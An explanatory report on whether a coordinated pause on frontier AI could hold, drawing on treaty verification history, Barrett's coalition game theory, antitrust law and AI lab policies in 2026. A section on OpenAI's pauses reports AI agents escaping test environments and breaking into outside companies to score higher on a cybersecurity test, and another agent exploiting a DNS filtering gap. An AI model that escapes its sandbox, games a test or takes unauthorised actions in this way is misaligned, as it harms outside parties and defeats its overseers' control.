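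The Soviet rate is probably too low for American AI companies, whose employees can travel, talk to journalists and change jobs. It may be a better guide to a secret state laboratory. Biopreparat also had fewer staff in its early years, which would make the true rate somewhat higher.

Intelligence agencies have a better record. Baker lists four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it acted after the war under special powers from the Security Council. Inspectors still had to confirm the tips, because other governments might not have believed an agency with an interest in the result. But the agencies also missed things for years, including most of the Soviet biological programme.

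### Did discovery lead to a response?

In game theory, a threat to resume racing assumes that the other side will act once it has evidence of defection. The United States did act in 1961, but the Soviet Union had left no doubt by announcing its tests, and American laboratories wanted to resume testing anyway. In the other cases, the response was slow, mild or indirect.

Governments often held back because they valued the agreement, or their relations with the violator, more than punishing a violation. Norway feared losing the whaling convention. Western leaders challenged Gorbachev privately, perhaps because they didn't want to weaken a reformer. The United States spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. Each of these choices may have been sensible, but together they suggest that a quick response to cheating on an AI pause is less certain than Gan's model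 assumes. Unless members had agreed in advance on what counts as proof and how to respond, they could use up the time available for a response arguing about both.

Iraq is the main exception, but its case was unusual. Inspectors could dismantle its programme because Iraq had just lost a war fought for other reasons. More generally, discovery helped by improving later rules. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and suspicion of the whalers eventually led to independent observers.

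### Cases missing from the record

These six cases can't be used to calculate how often states cheat. Five of them are well known because somebody cheated in secret and others found out. Treaties that states obeyed attract less attention, and violations that nobody discovered attract no attention at all.

High compliance can also be misleading, because states tend to sign what they already mean to do. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads under the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections lapsed. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Similarly, a country with few advanced chips could go years without breaking a promise not to train frontier models, but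 this would not show that the promise had restrained it.

The same problem makes it hard to judge strong inspections by their results. Baker found no known major failures under the strongest system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement, which prohibit the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. Weaker earlier systems did have failures. This could mean that strong inspections deter cheating, but states that plan to cheat may also refuse to accept them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while under the Additional Protocol, and Baker describes the protocol's ability to find secret weapons work as nearly untested.

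Some cheating must still be unknown, but Baker gives two reasons to think there have been few hidden nuclear weapons programmes. A bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if other countries know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

Neither reason is very reassuring for AI. A government with a secret lead might gain most by keeping quiet until it was ready to use that lead, much as the Soviet whalers gained from secrecy. Outsiders learned the full extent of the Soviet violations only after the state collapsed, and of Iraq's only after it lost a war, so they may never learn what more stable governments have hidden.

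### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Baker draws "qualified optimism" from the nuclear record. With enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on very large training runs should present few problems that nuclear inspectors haven't already managed. Like uranium, chips are physical objects with many legitimate uses, and inspectors can keep accounts of them. Chips should be easier to track in one respect, because far fewer companies can make them than can mine or process uranium.

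The inspections might not cost much more than nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in 2019 and 2020, and Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, not all of which had advanced AI chips. Baker's calculation covers only rules on very large training runs, not the low compute limits that some proposals set.

The comparison is weaker for checking what the chips are doing. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, and makers of a long-range missile have to flight-test it before they can rely on it. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, and developers can test the model inside the data centre. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify a rule by examining software.

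There is also no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms-control checks rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute. This is a good reason to define a pause by chips and computation, even though they are only a rough guide to danger.

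Research on algorithms resembles research on pathogens because a small team can do it in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, half a century after states signed it. An agreement that tried to restrict algorithms as well as chips would have the problems of both that convention and a missile treaty.

Inspectors also learn less from watching a developer delete a model than from watching a country destroy missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other cut up missiles that would take years to replace, but a developer can keep a copy of a deleted model on a few hard drives.

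The greatest difference may be speed. If the delays in the six cases were typical of how long detection takes, they would give these chances of discovering a violation within 12 months:

| Case | Delay before discovery | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 3 years | 28% |
| Iraq | 10 years | 10% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 17 years | 6% |
| Whaling convention | 45 years | 2% |

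All four figures are below the 32 percent needed for deterrence in Gan's payoff table. A rate estimated from a single case is very rough, and governments watching for an AI breakout would have better satellites and look harder. But the INF figure, the highest of the four, measures only the time until the first suspicions, and the United States took another five years to confront Russia.

Baker advises starting with a limited inspection system that members can expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. States that had lived with inspectors at research reactors found it easier to accept them elsewhere. This is sound advice, but the nuclear improvements took decades, and the most important one came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Countries that wait for a similar failure before strengthening AI inspections may not get the chance to learn from it.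 The first agreement should therefore include the power to expand inspections, so that members don't have to negotiate and ratify a new agreement after they discover a gap.

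## What happened when restrictions bound only some of the players?

Iraq and the Soviet Union broke their promises. International law lets every country choose which treaties to join, so a state can avoid breaking a promise by never making it. Economists who study environmental treaties have tried to work out how many countries will join anyway.

### How many countries will sign?

Scott Barrett's economics paper *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players. Suppose ten countries can each hold back from something harmful. When one holds back, all ten gain 1, but the country holding back also loses 2.5. A country that holds back alone has a net loss of 1.5, so without a treaty nobody does. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

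Barrett assumes that each country decides for itself whether to sign, and that the members then do whatever is best for them as a group and keep their word. The payoffs when the members hold back are:

| Number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders |

If the treaty had only one or two members, they would do better to stop holding back, which would leave every country with 0. Three members gain by holding back. If one of them left, the other two would stop holding back and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. With four members, one could leave and the other three would still hold back, so its payoff would rise from 1.5 to 3. The treaty therefore ends up with three members. Together the ten countries get 22.5 out of a possible 75.

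In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 2.5, the treaty would need all ten countries and could keep them, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that treaties can hold the most members when there is least to gain from them.

Repeating the game doesn't help much. In the yearly game between two countries described earlier, each threatened to race forever if the other cheated. Barrett objects that governments can always renegotiate, so a threat works only if the countries that have to carry it out wouldn't rather forgive. Suppose one of ten countries cheats and then returns to restraint. The other nine are supposed to punish it by abandoning restraint for a round, but each gets 1 by punishing and 7.5 by forgiving, so they forgive. With four countries, the punishers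 still get more by forgiving, 1.5 rather than 1. With three, they get 1 by punishing and only 0.5 by forgiving, so the limit is again three.

Barrett argues that getting countries to join a treaty is harder than getting them to comply with it. The worst violation a member can commit is to act as if it had never signed, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter smaller violations. This holds only if the other members can see the violations, which Barrett assumes in the model.

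Other models also predict small treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a review of this research, reports that typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) finds a maximum of three members, whatever the costs and benefits, in a version of the model where members choose how much to cut and deeper cuts are increasingly expensive.

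Real treaties often have far more members. One reason may be that many require little of their members. Another, according to Harstad, is that members can respond to a country's refusal to join by signing only a short agreement. Countries invest less in clean technology when new talks are close, because a country that has already invested will have to accept a tighter limit. A country that stays out therefore loses some of the benefit it hoped to get without contributing.

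### What changes when the outsiders are rivals

Outsiders in Barrett's example benefit from the treaty without hurting its members. In an AI race, an outsider could also use the members' pause to gain a strategic lead. Suppose this lead lowers each member's payoff by 2 for as long as anyone stays out. Three members would then get −1.5 each, and the smallest group that gains by holding back is five. If the lead lowers each member's payoff by 7, members gain only if all ten join.

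A treaty among all ten countries is then stable, because any country that left would end the treaty and lose 7.5. But no smaller group can start it. Rivalry can therefore turn a restriction that a few countries could have kept by themselves into one that needs every country that matters.

For AI, the number of countries that need to take part may be small. Barrett finds that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in this kind of game, while three sometimes can't. This favours a deal between the United States and China, provided no third country is close enough to gain a threatening lead.

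Outsiders also bear the danger from AI, but this doesn't always give them a reason to join. The effect depends on how much of the danger a country removes by stopping its own programme. If each country's restraint gave everyone a benefit of 2 instead of 1, the stable treaty in the original example would shrink from three members to two, because two members would now carry on after a third had left. If the benefit were 3, each country would hold back without any treaty, since it would gain more from its own restraint than the 2.5 it gave up.

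Aarne and Petrie argue that AI agreements are more stable when defecting first adds little to a state's chance of winning and when the agreement greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The reduced risk does more to keep members in than to bring outsiders in, because a member that leaves may restart the race and bring the danger back, while an outsider whose rivals keep pausing gets the lead and much of the extra safety.

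### Nuclear tests in the open air

France and China did not join the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement that allowed its parties to test nuclear weapons only underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 23 Chinese atmospheric tests, all after the treaty, since China's first test was in October 1964. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests, at least 41 of them after 1963.

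The treaty's members did not join non-members in testing in the atmosphere. They could hold back because the treaty let them test underground. The United States carried out 45 tests in 1964 and 56 in 1968. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department has acknowledged that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons".

The United States even found nuclear tests by countries outside the treaty useful. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a secret Pentagon programme, NICE DOG, that collected data on the effects of French explosions in the Pacific. In 1972 State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests and might violate the treaty, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

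The two superpowers were also lenient with each other. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbade. An American test in December 1970 sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected particles from it. The two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise such leaks.

France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice and sent naval ships to the test area. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* attributes the decision to international pressure. China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. When Washington complained about a Chinese test in 1976, a Chinese diplomat replied that the United States "had no credentials" to object because it had done the same. Neither France nor China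 ever joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Both outsiders stopped atmospheric testing only after they had caught up in one important respect, the hydrogen bomb, which China had tested in 1967 and France in 1968. Pressure probably did affect France, but a country can give up atmospheric tests much more easily once it has developed the weapon they were for.

### Stopping while others test

Two later Soviet moratoria are closer to a partial pause on AI, because they stopped all Soviet nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced the first unilaterally in 1985. In 1986 it carried out no tests, while the United States carried out 14, France eight and Britain one. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 and set off 23 devices that year.

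Mikhail Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to Soviet nuclear testing in October 1991, and this time others followed. Members of the US Congress responded with a bill for an American moratorium. France declared its own in April 1992, and later that year Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993.

China never joined in, and carried out seven tests between 1993 and 1996. France broke its moratorium with six tests in 1995 and 1996. The United States and Russia still didn't resume testing. In September 1996 all four countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear tests but has not entered into force.

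The American law also banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times from 2006. The law therefore allowed the United States to resume testing, but the Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists no American test since September 1992.

The main difference between the two moratoria is that the Soviet Union's chief rival joined the second. The Cold War was also ending, and protests in Kazakhstan had just forced Moscow to close its test site there. Each additional test was also worth less. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests in all and the Soviet Union 715, compared with 45 for China, so neither had much to fear from a few more Chinese tests. An AI developer only a few months ahead of its nearest rival has more to fear if that rival keeps working.

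### Emissions that move abroad

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had more serious gaps. By Harstad's count, only 37 countries committed to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China and other developing countries had no binding targets. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, blames the negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables while giving little thought to what would make countries join or comply.

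Countries that stay outside an agreement can also undo some of what its members achieve. If a carbon limit makes steel more expensive to produce in one country, steelmaking may move to a country without a limit. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the resulting rise in outsiders' emissions as a share of the members' cuts, so a rate of 100 percent means the restriction has moved emissions without reducing the total.

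Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, look for leakage in trade data by calculating how much carbon dioxide was emitted to produce the goods that countries bought from each other. Binding commitments under Kyoto raised the carbon in members' imports from countries without commitments by about 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is not a leakage rate, because it doesn't compare the increase with the cuts at home. The commitments also reduced members' domestic emissions by about 7 percent without reducing their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. Taken literally, this means a leakage rate of around 100 percent.

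That figure is probably too pessimistic to rely on. Simulations of climate policies give more moderate rates, although Aichele and Felbermayr point out that simulations are sensitive to their assumptions. China's exports were also growing very quickly in the same years for reasons unrelated to Kyoto, and the two effects are hard to separate completely. The existence of leakage is better established than its size. Schroeder and Stracca, in *Carbon leakage and international cooperation*, find that carbon taxes also cause leakage, especially in countries more open to trade.

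A partial pause on AI could leak in a similar way if researchers, customers and new data centres moved to countries outside it. The damage might be greater, because those countries would gain capability as well as business. But a country needs advanced chips to attract frontier developers, and few companies make them.

Governments replaced Kyoto's approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nearly every country joined, partly because the agreement required less of them by letting each set its own target. Harstad's models show that a modest agreement among many countries may achieve more than a strict one among a few. That approach would work less well for an AI pause if a single country with a weak target could build the system that everyone feared.

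### A treaty that outsiders wanted to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its members agreed not to trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

A small change to Barrett's first example shows why this can work. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.5. With four members, an outsider gets 4 − 2 = 2 by staying out and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by joining, so it joins. The next country has a stronger reason to join, and so on until all ten are in. But with only two members, an outsider would still prefer to stay out, so somebody has to assemble the first few. *Earth stewardship* describes the general effect as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, much like the assurance game between two countries.

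Threats to restrict trade often fail because the restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that leakage made the Montreal Protocol's threat believable, because if members had kept trading with outsiders, production of the chemicals would have moved abroad and the members' own sacrifices would have been wasted. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members signaled that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

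The treaty also addressed an easier problem than Kyoto. According to Barrett, a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The main task was to bring in poorer countries, and rich members covered their costs of complying. These payments also made it fairer to threaten countries that cared less about the ozone layer.

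Barrett doubts that trade restrictions could do as much for the climate as they did for the ozone layer, because making almost any product causes emissions and customs officers can't work out how much. AI chips are closer to the ozone case because they are a specific product that most countries have to import. That is why several proposals would penalize countries outside an AI agreement by restricting their access to chips.

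Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol didn't prevent cheating. The protocol banned production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, worldwide from 2010, but scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of the gas were rising. Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019).

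The researchers used measurements from two air-monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and computer models of how the wind carries pollution. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth that the region's emissions in 2014–2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year above their earlier level. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Chemistry World's *China identified as source of unexpected rise in CFC emissions*.

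The measurements couldn't show which factories were responsible, but the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen again. Other countries could discover the violation without China's permission because the gas drifted across the border, but discovering it still took around five years.

### When scientists stop their own research

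Research moratoria restrict what people may investigate, so they resemble a pause on AI research more closely than the environmental treaties do. On 26 July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would have given bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have, and the other would have linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

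The letter was not binding, but by most accounts scientists complied, and there is little sign that the work moved to other countries. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, signed the letter, so leaders in the field were asking for a delay that would set back their own work as much as anyone's. The delay was also short. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California refined and partly lifted the ban, according to *Trust in Science*, and safety rules replaced it.

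The moratorium depended on scientists who published their work and cared what their colleagues thought of them, so it could not have restrained a secret state laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but the Soviet government was already breaking it.

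In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. Foreign and privately funded laboratories that didn't depend on American grants could continue. It is unclear how much work moved to them.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before paying for them. Like the 1974 moratorium, it ended because its organisers had a replacement ready, not because outsiders had pulled ahead. But gain-of-function research offered outsiders no obvious route to dominance, and much of it depended on public money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a similar pause in government funding would hardly affect it.

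### Why some restrictions survived their outsiders

The cases suggest that a restriction can survive one determined outsider. France and China tested in the atmosphere for years, but the members didn't resume atmospheric testing. China's tests in the 1990s didn't restart American or Russian testing either. In both periods the members had something to fall back on, first underground tests and later far more testing experience than China.

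The Soviet moratorium of 1985 is the clearest case of an outsider undoing a restriction. The outsider was the United States, the country the Soviet Union most wanted to keep up with, and the moratorium left the Soviet Union no other way to test. If the United States paused frontier AI alone while China raced, it would be in a similar position, but with a lead. If the two paused together while third countries lagged well behind, their position would be more like that of the nuclear powers in the 1990s.

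The Kyoto Protocol failed more slowly. Most members kept their commitments, but leakage, the shift of emissions to countries without binding targets, cancelled some of the benefit. A pause on AI could fail like this too, with every member in compliance while frontier development moved outside the agreement, and counting violations would not reveal the shift.

Outsiders changed course for different reasons. Trade restrictions and payments made joining the Montreal Protocol worth more than staying out. France gave up atmospheric tests under pressure from its Pacific neighbours, but it had already tested its hydrogen bomb. Similar pressure would be of little use in an AI pause if the outsider agreed to stop only after reaching the capability the pause was meant to prevent.

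No outsider in these cases could have gained a decisive advantage over the members within a year or two. The Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests in 1986 and lost little that it couldn't recover, so it had time to see whether the United States would stop testing too. By the earlier catch-up estimates, an AI leader could wait three to 16 months to see whether its rivals would also pause.

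## What have AI companies done when their rivals were free to continue?

A company that pauses usually has less time than a country before a rival overtakes it, because its nearest rival may be level with it or only weeks behind. The open letter of March 2023 asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no lab paused. He thinks none did so because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

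Amodei also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Either this or competition from rivals would have been enough to keep companies from pausing, so the failure of that year's open letter calling for a pause is poor evidence of what they would do once extra time was clearly useful.

### A pause with a trigger

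Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a narrower scheme later in 2023. Developers would stop only when tests found a dangerous capability:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research.
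3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The third step matters most for competition. A developer has less to lose by being honest about a danger it finds if everyone has to stop, whereas if it must stop alone, it has a reason not to look very hard. But a developer that is behind might want to trigger a shared pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar" and where to set the thresholds.

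### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies wrote their own rules, and two of the best-known sets came to depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. A new clause lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

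Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train any model before it could guarantee that the safeguards would be sufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that the company dropped this promise and now commits to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued.

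Kaplan's argument is stronger for a company than for a country. In Gan's simulation, a leading country that pauses alone has a year for safety research before its follower catches up, but a lab with an equally advanced rival would not get that year.

A promise to match rivals sets no minimum level of caution. Each company has to stay careful while all the others do, but if one lapses, the rest may lower their own standards without breaking the promise. OpenAI's clause carries the same danger, although the public announcement at least gives rivals a chance to dispute OpenAI's account of what they did.

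In June 2026 Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks cheating would be much harder to detect than under missile treaties, since training runs are easier to hide than silos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

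The offer fits the February decision, because Anthropic declined to stop alone in both cases. Anthropic also gave up little by making the offer, since nobody could yet do the checking it required. However, the company promised to research the systems needed for that checking and help build them.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording.

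Amodei's September essay defined "pacing" as taking adequate time to make models safe, and explicitly not as halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with the June essay, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The November essay also proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people.

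### OpenAI's two pauses

Meanwhile OpenAI, whose framework allowed for careless rivals, actually stopped some of its work twice.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks in the summer | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Immediate reasons | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model had critical cyber capabilities | An AI agent's escape from a test environment |
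| When OpenAI gave details | 18 August, after the two weeks were over | 25 September, five days in |

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

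The framework required this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development if a model reached the critical level, and that it had never before paused such work over safety. The company says it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its defences (quoted in Constellation Research, *OpenAI*). The delay to Astra was short, and the model was on sale by 11 September (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

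The second pause followed a smaller incident, which the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 described in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and the paid interface for developers kept running during the pause.

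OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to restart. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

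During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company wasn't satisfied with its control over unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

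OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. After the August announcement, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the finding about Astra could have obliged Anthropic to stop work on similar models.

Anthropic did take smaller steps in response to its own incidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had got out of the test environment. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the set-up of some training environments and suspended non-essential training.

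Rivals also kept releasing models. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Developers must have done most of the work on those models earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of how much the pauses hurt OpenAI. OpenAI's position afterwards is better evidence. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days before and which held the record on Epoch AI's general index. If the pauses set OpenAI back, the effect was small or brief.

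### Do these pauses test the theory?

OpenAI's two pauses are only a weak test of how rivals respond to a pause. Together they lasted about 25 days, roughly a seventh of what the 2023 letter asked for. In Gan's model, even a three-month lead takes at least three months to close, so no distant follower could have overtaken OpenAI in that time. Rivals also had little chance to react, because they learned the details of the first pause after it had ended and had six days' notice of the second.

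The pauses were probably a small sacrifice for another reason too. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Chips that were not training models could have served customers instead, though OpenAI may not have used them this way.

More importantly, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Suppose a short pause costs a company c in lost progress and lowers the chance of another incident by p, and that an incident would cost the company itself L. Pausing then pays if

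pL > c

whatever its rivals do. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm faces lawsuits, angry customers and politicians, so L is large and p may be too. The prisoner's dilemma concerns a different kind of harm, which falls on everyone, so that a company which stops pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

A proper test would require a lab to pause for longer than its lead, over a danger common to all labs, while a close rival continued. Nothing like that happened between 2023 and 2026. The two pauses do show that a leading lab can stop despite competition.

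After its pause, OpenAI called for common rules. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause set it back competitively and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. Under its proposal, developers would have to show at successive thresholds that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

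### Would an agreement be legal?

Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Such a deal could be illegal in the United States, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

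Felstead compares the legal risk of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | The public and whistleblowers | Nobody can enforce it | Low |
| Labs sign a contract with each other | The other labs | A lab can pay the penalty and carry on | High |
| Each lab signs with the same auditor | The auditor | Labs may not want to give one auditor so much power | Lower, but still real |
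| The law requires a pause | A regulator | A legislature has to act | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, supposed that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead is less sure, because one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. He points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists.

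Safety might not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the Supreme Court that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A judge might treat catastrophic AI risks differently. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

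Felstead thinks that a statute requiring pauses would be the cleanest solution, and that new federal guidance on cooperation between competitors would help in the meantime. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into such guidance. In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of what OpenAI does by itself, but it may not be true of a binding pause with Anthropic or Google.

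### Employees who might leave

A lab that pauses could also lose the people who built its lead. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that capabilities researchers have high status, inside knowledge and rare skills. If a pause leaves them with nothing to do, they can take these to a lab that hasn't paused. The pausing lab then falls behind faster, and the danger moves to the other lab. A lab that expects this has another reason never to pause.

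The post suggests warning staff early, planning other projects for them and offering paid leave, possibly for years. One reader adds that companies should pay in money rather than shares in future profits, which would lose value during a pause. Another proposes giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if capability work stops. A sceptical reader replies that a lab would be spending its fortune to keep people idle while rivals trained new staff or used AI instead.

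Events in 2026 partly support the opposite view. Employees at several labs asked for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and OpenAI delayed a model because of its researchers' concerns. Amodei also uses recruitment to encourage safety at other companies. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

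But an employee gives up far less by signing a statement than by going a year without capability work. Owning shares could make that difference larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public. OpenAI has postponed its offering beyond this year while it works on safety. OpenAI's two pauses were too short to show whether employees would leave.

### Evaluators inside the companies

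In his September essay, Amodei made one promise that Anthropic could carry out alone. It would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, including office space, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Altman made the same promise within a day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

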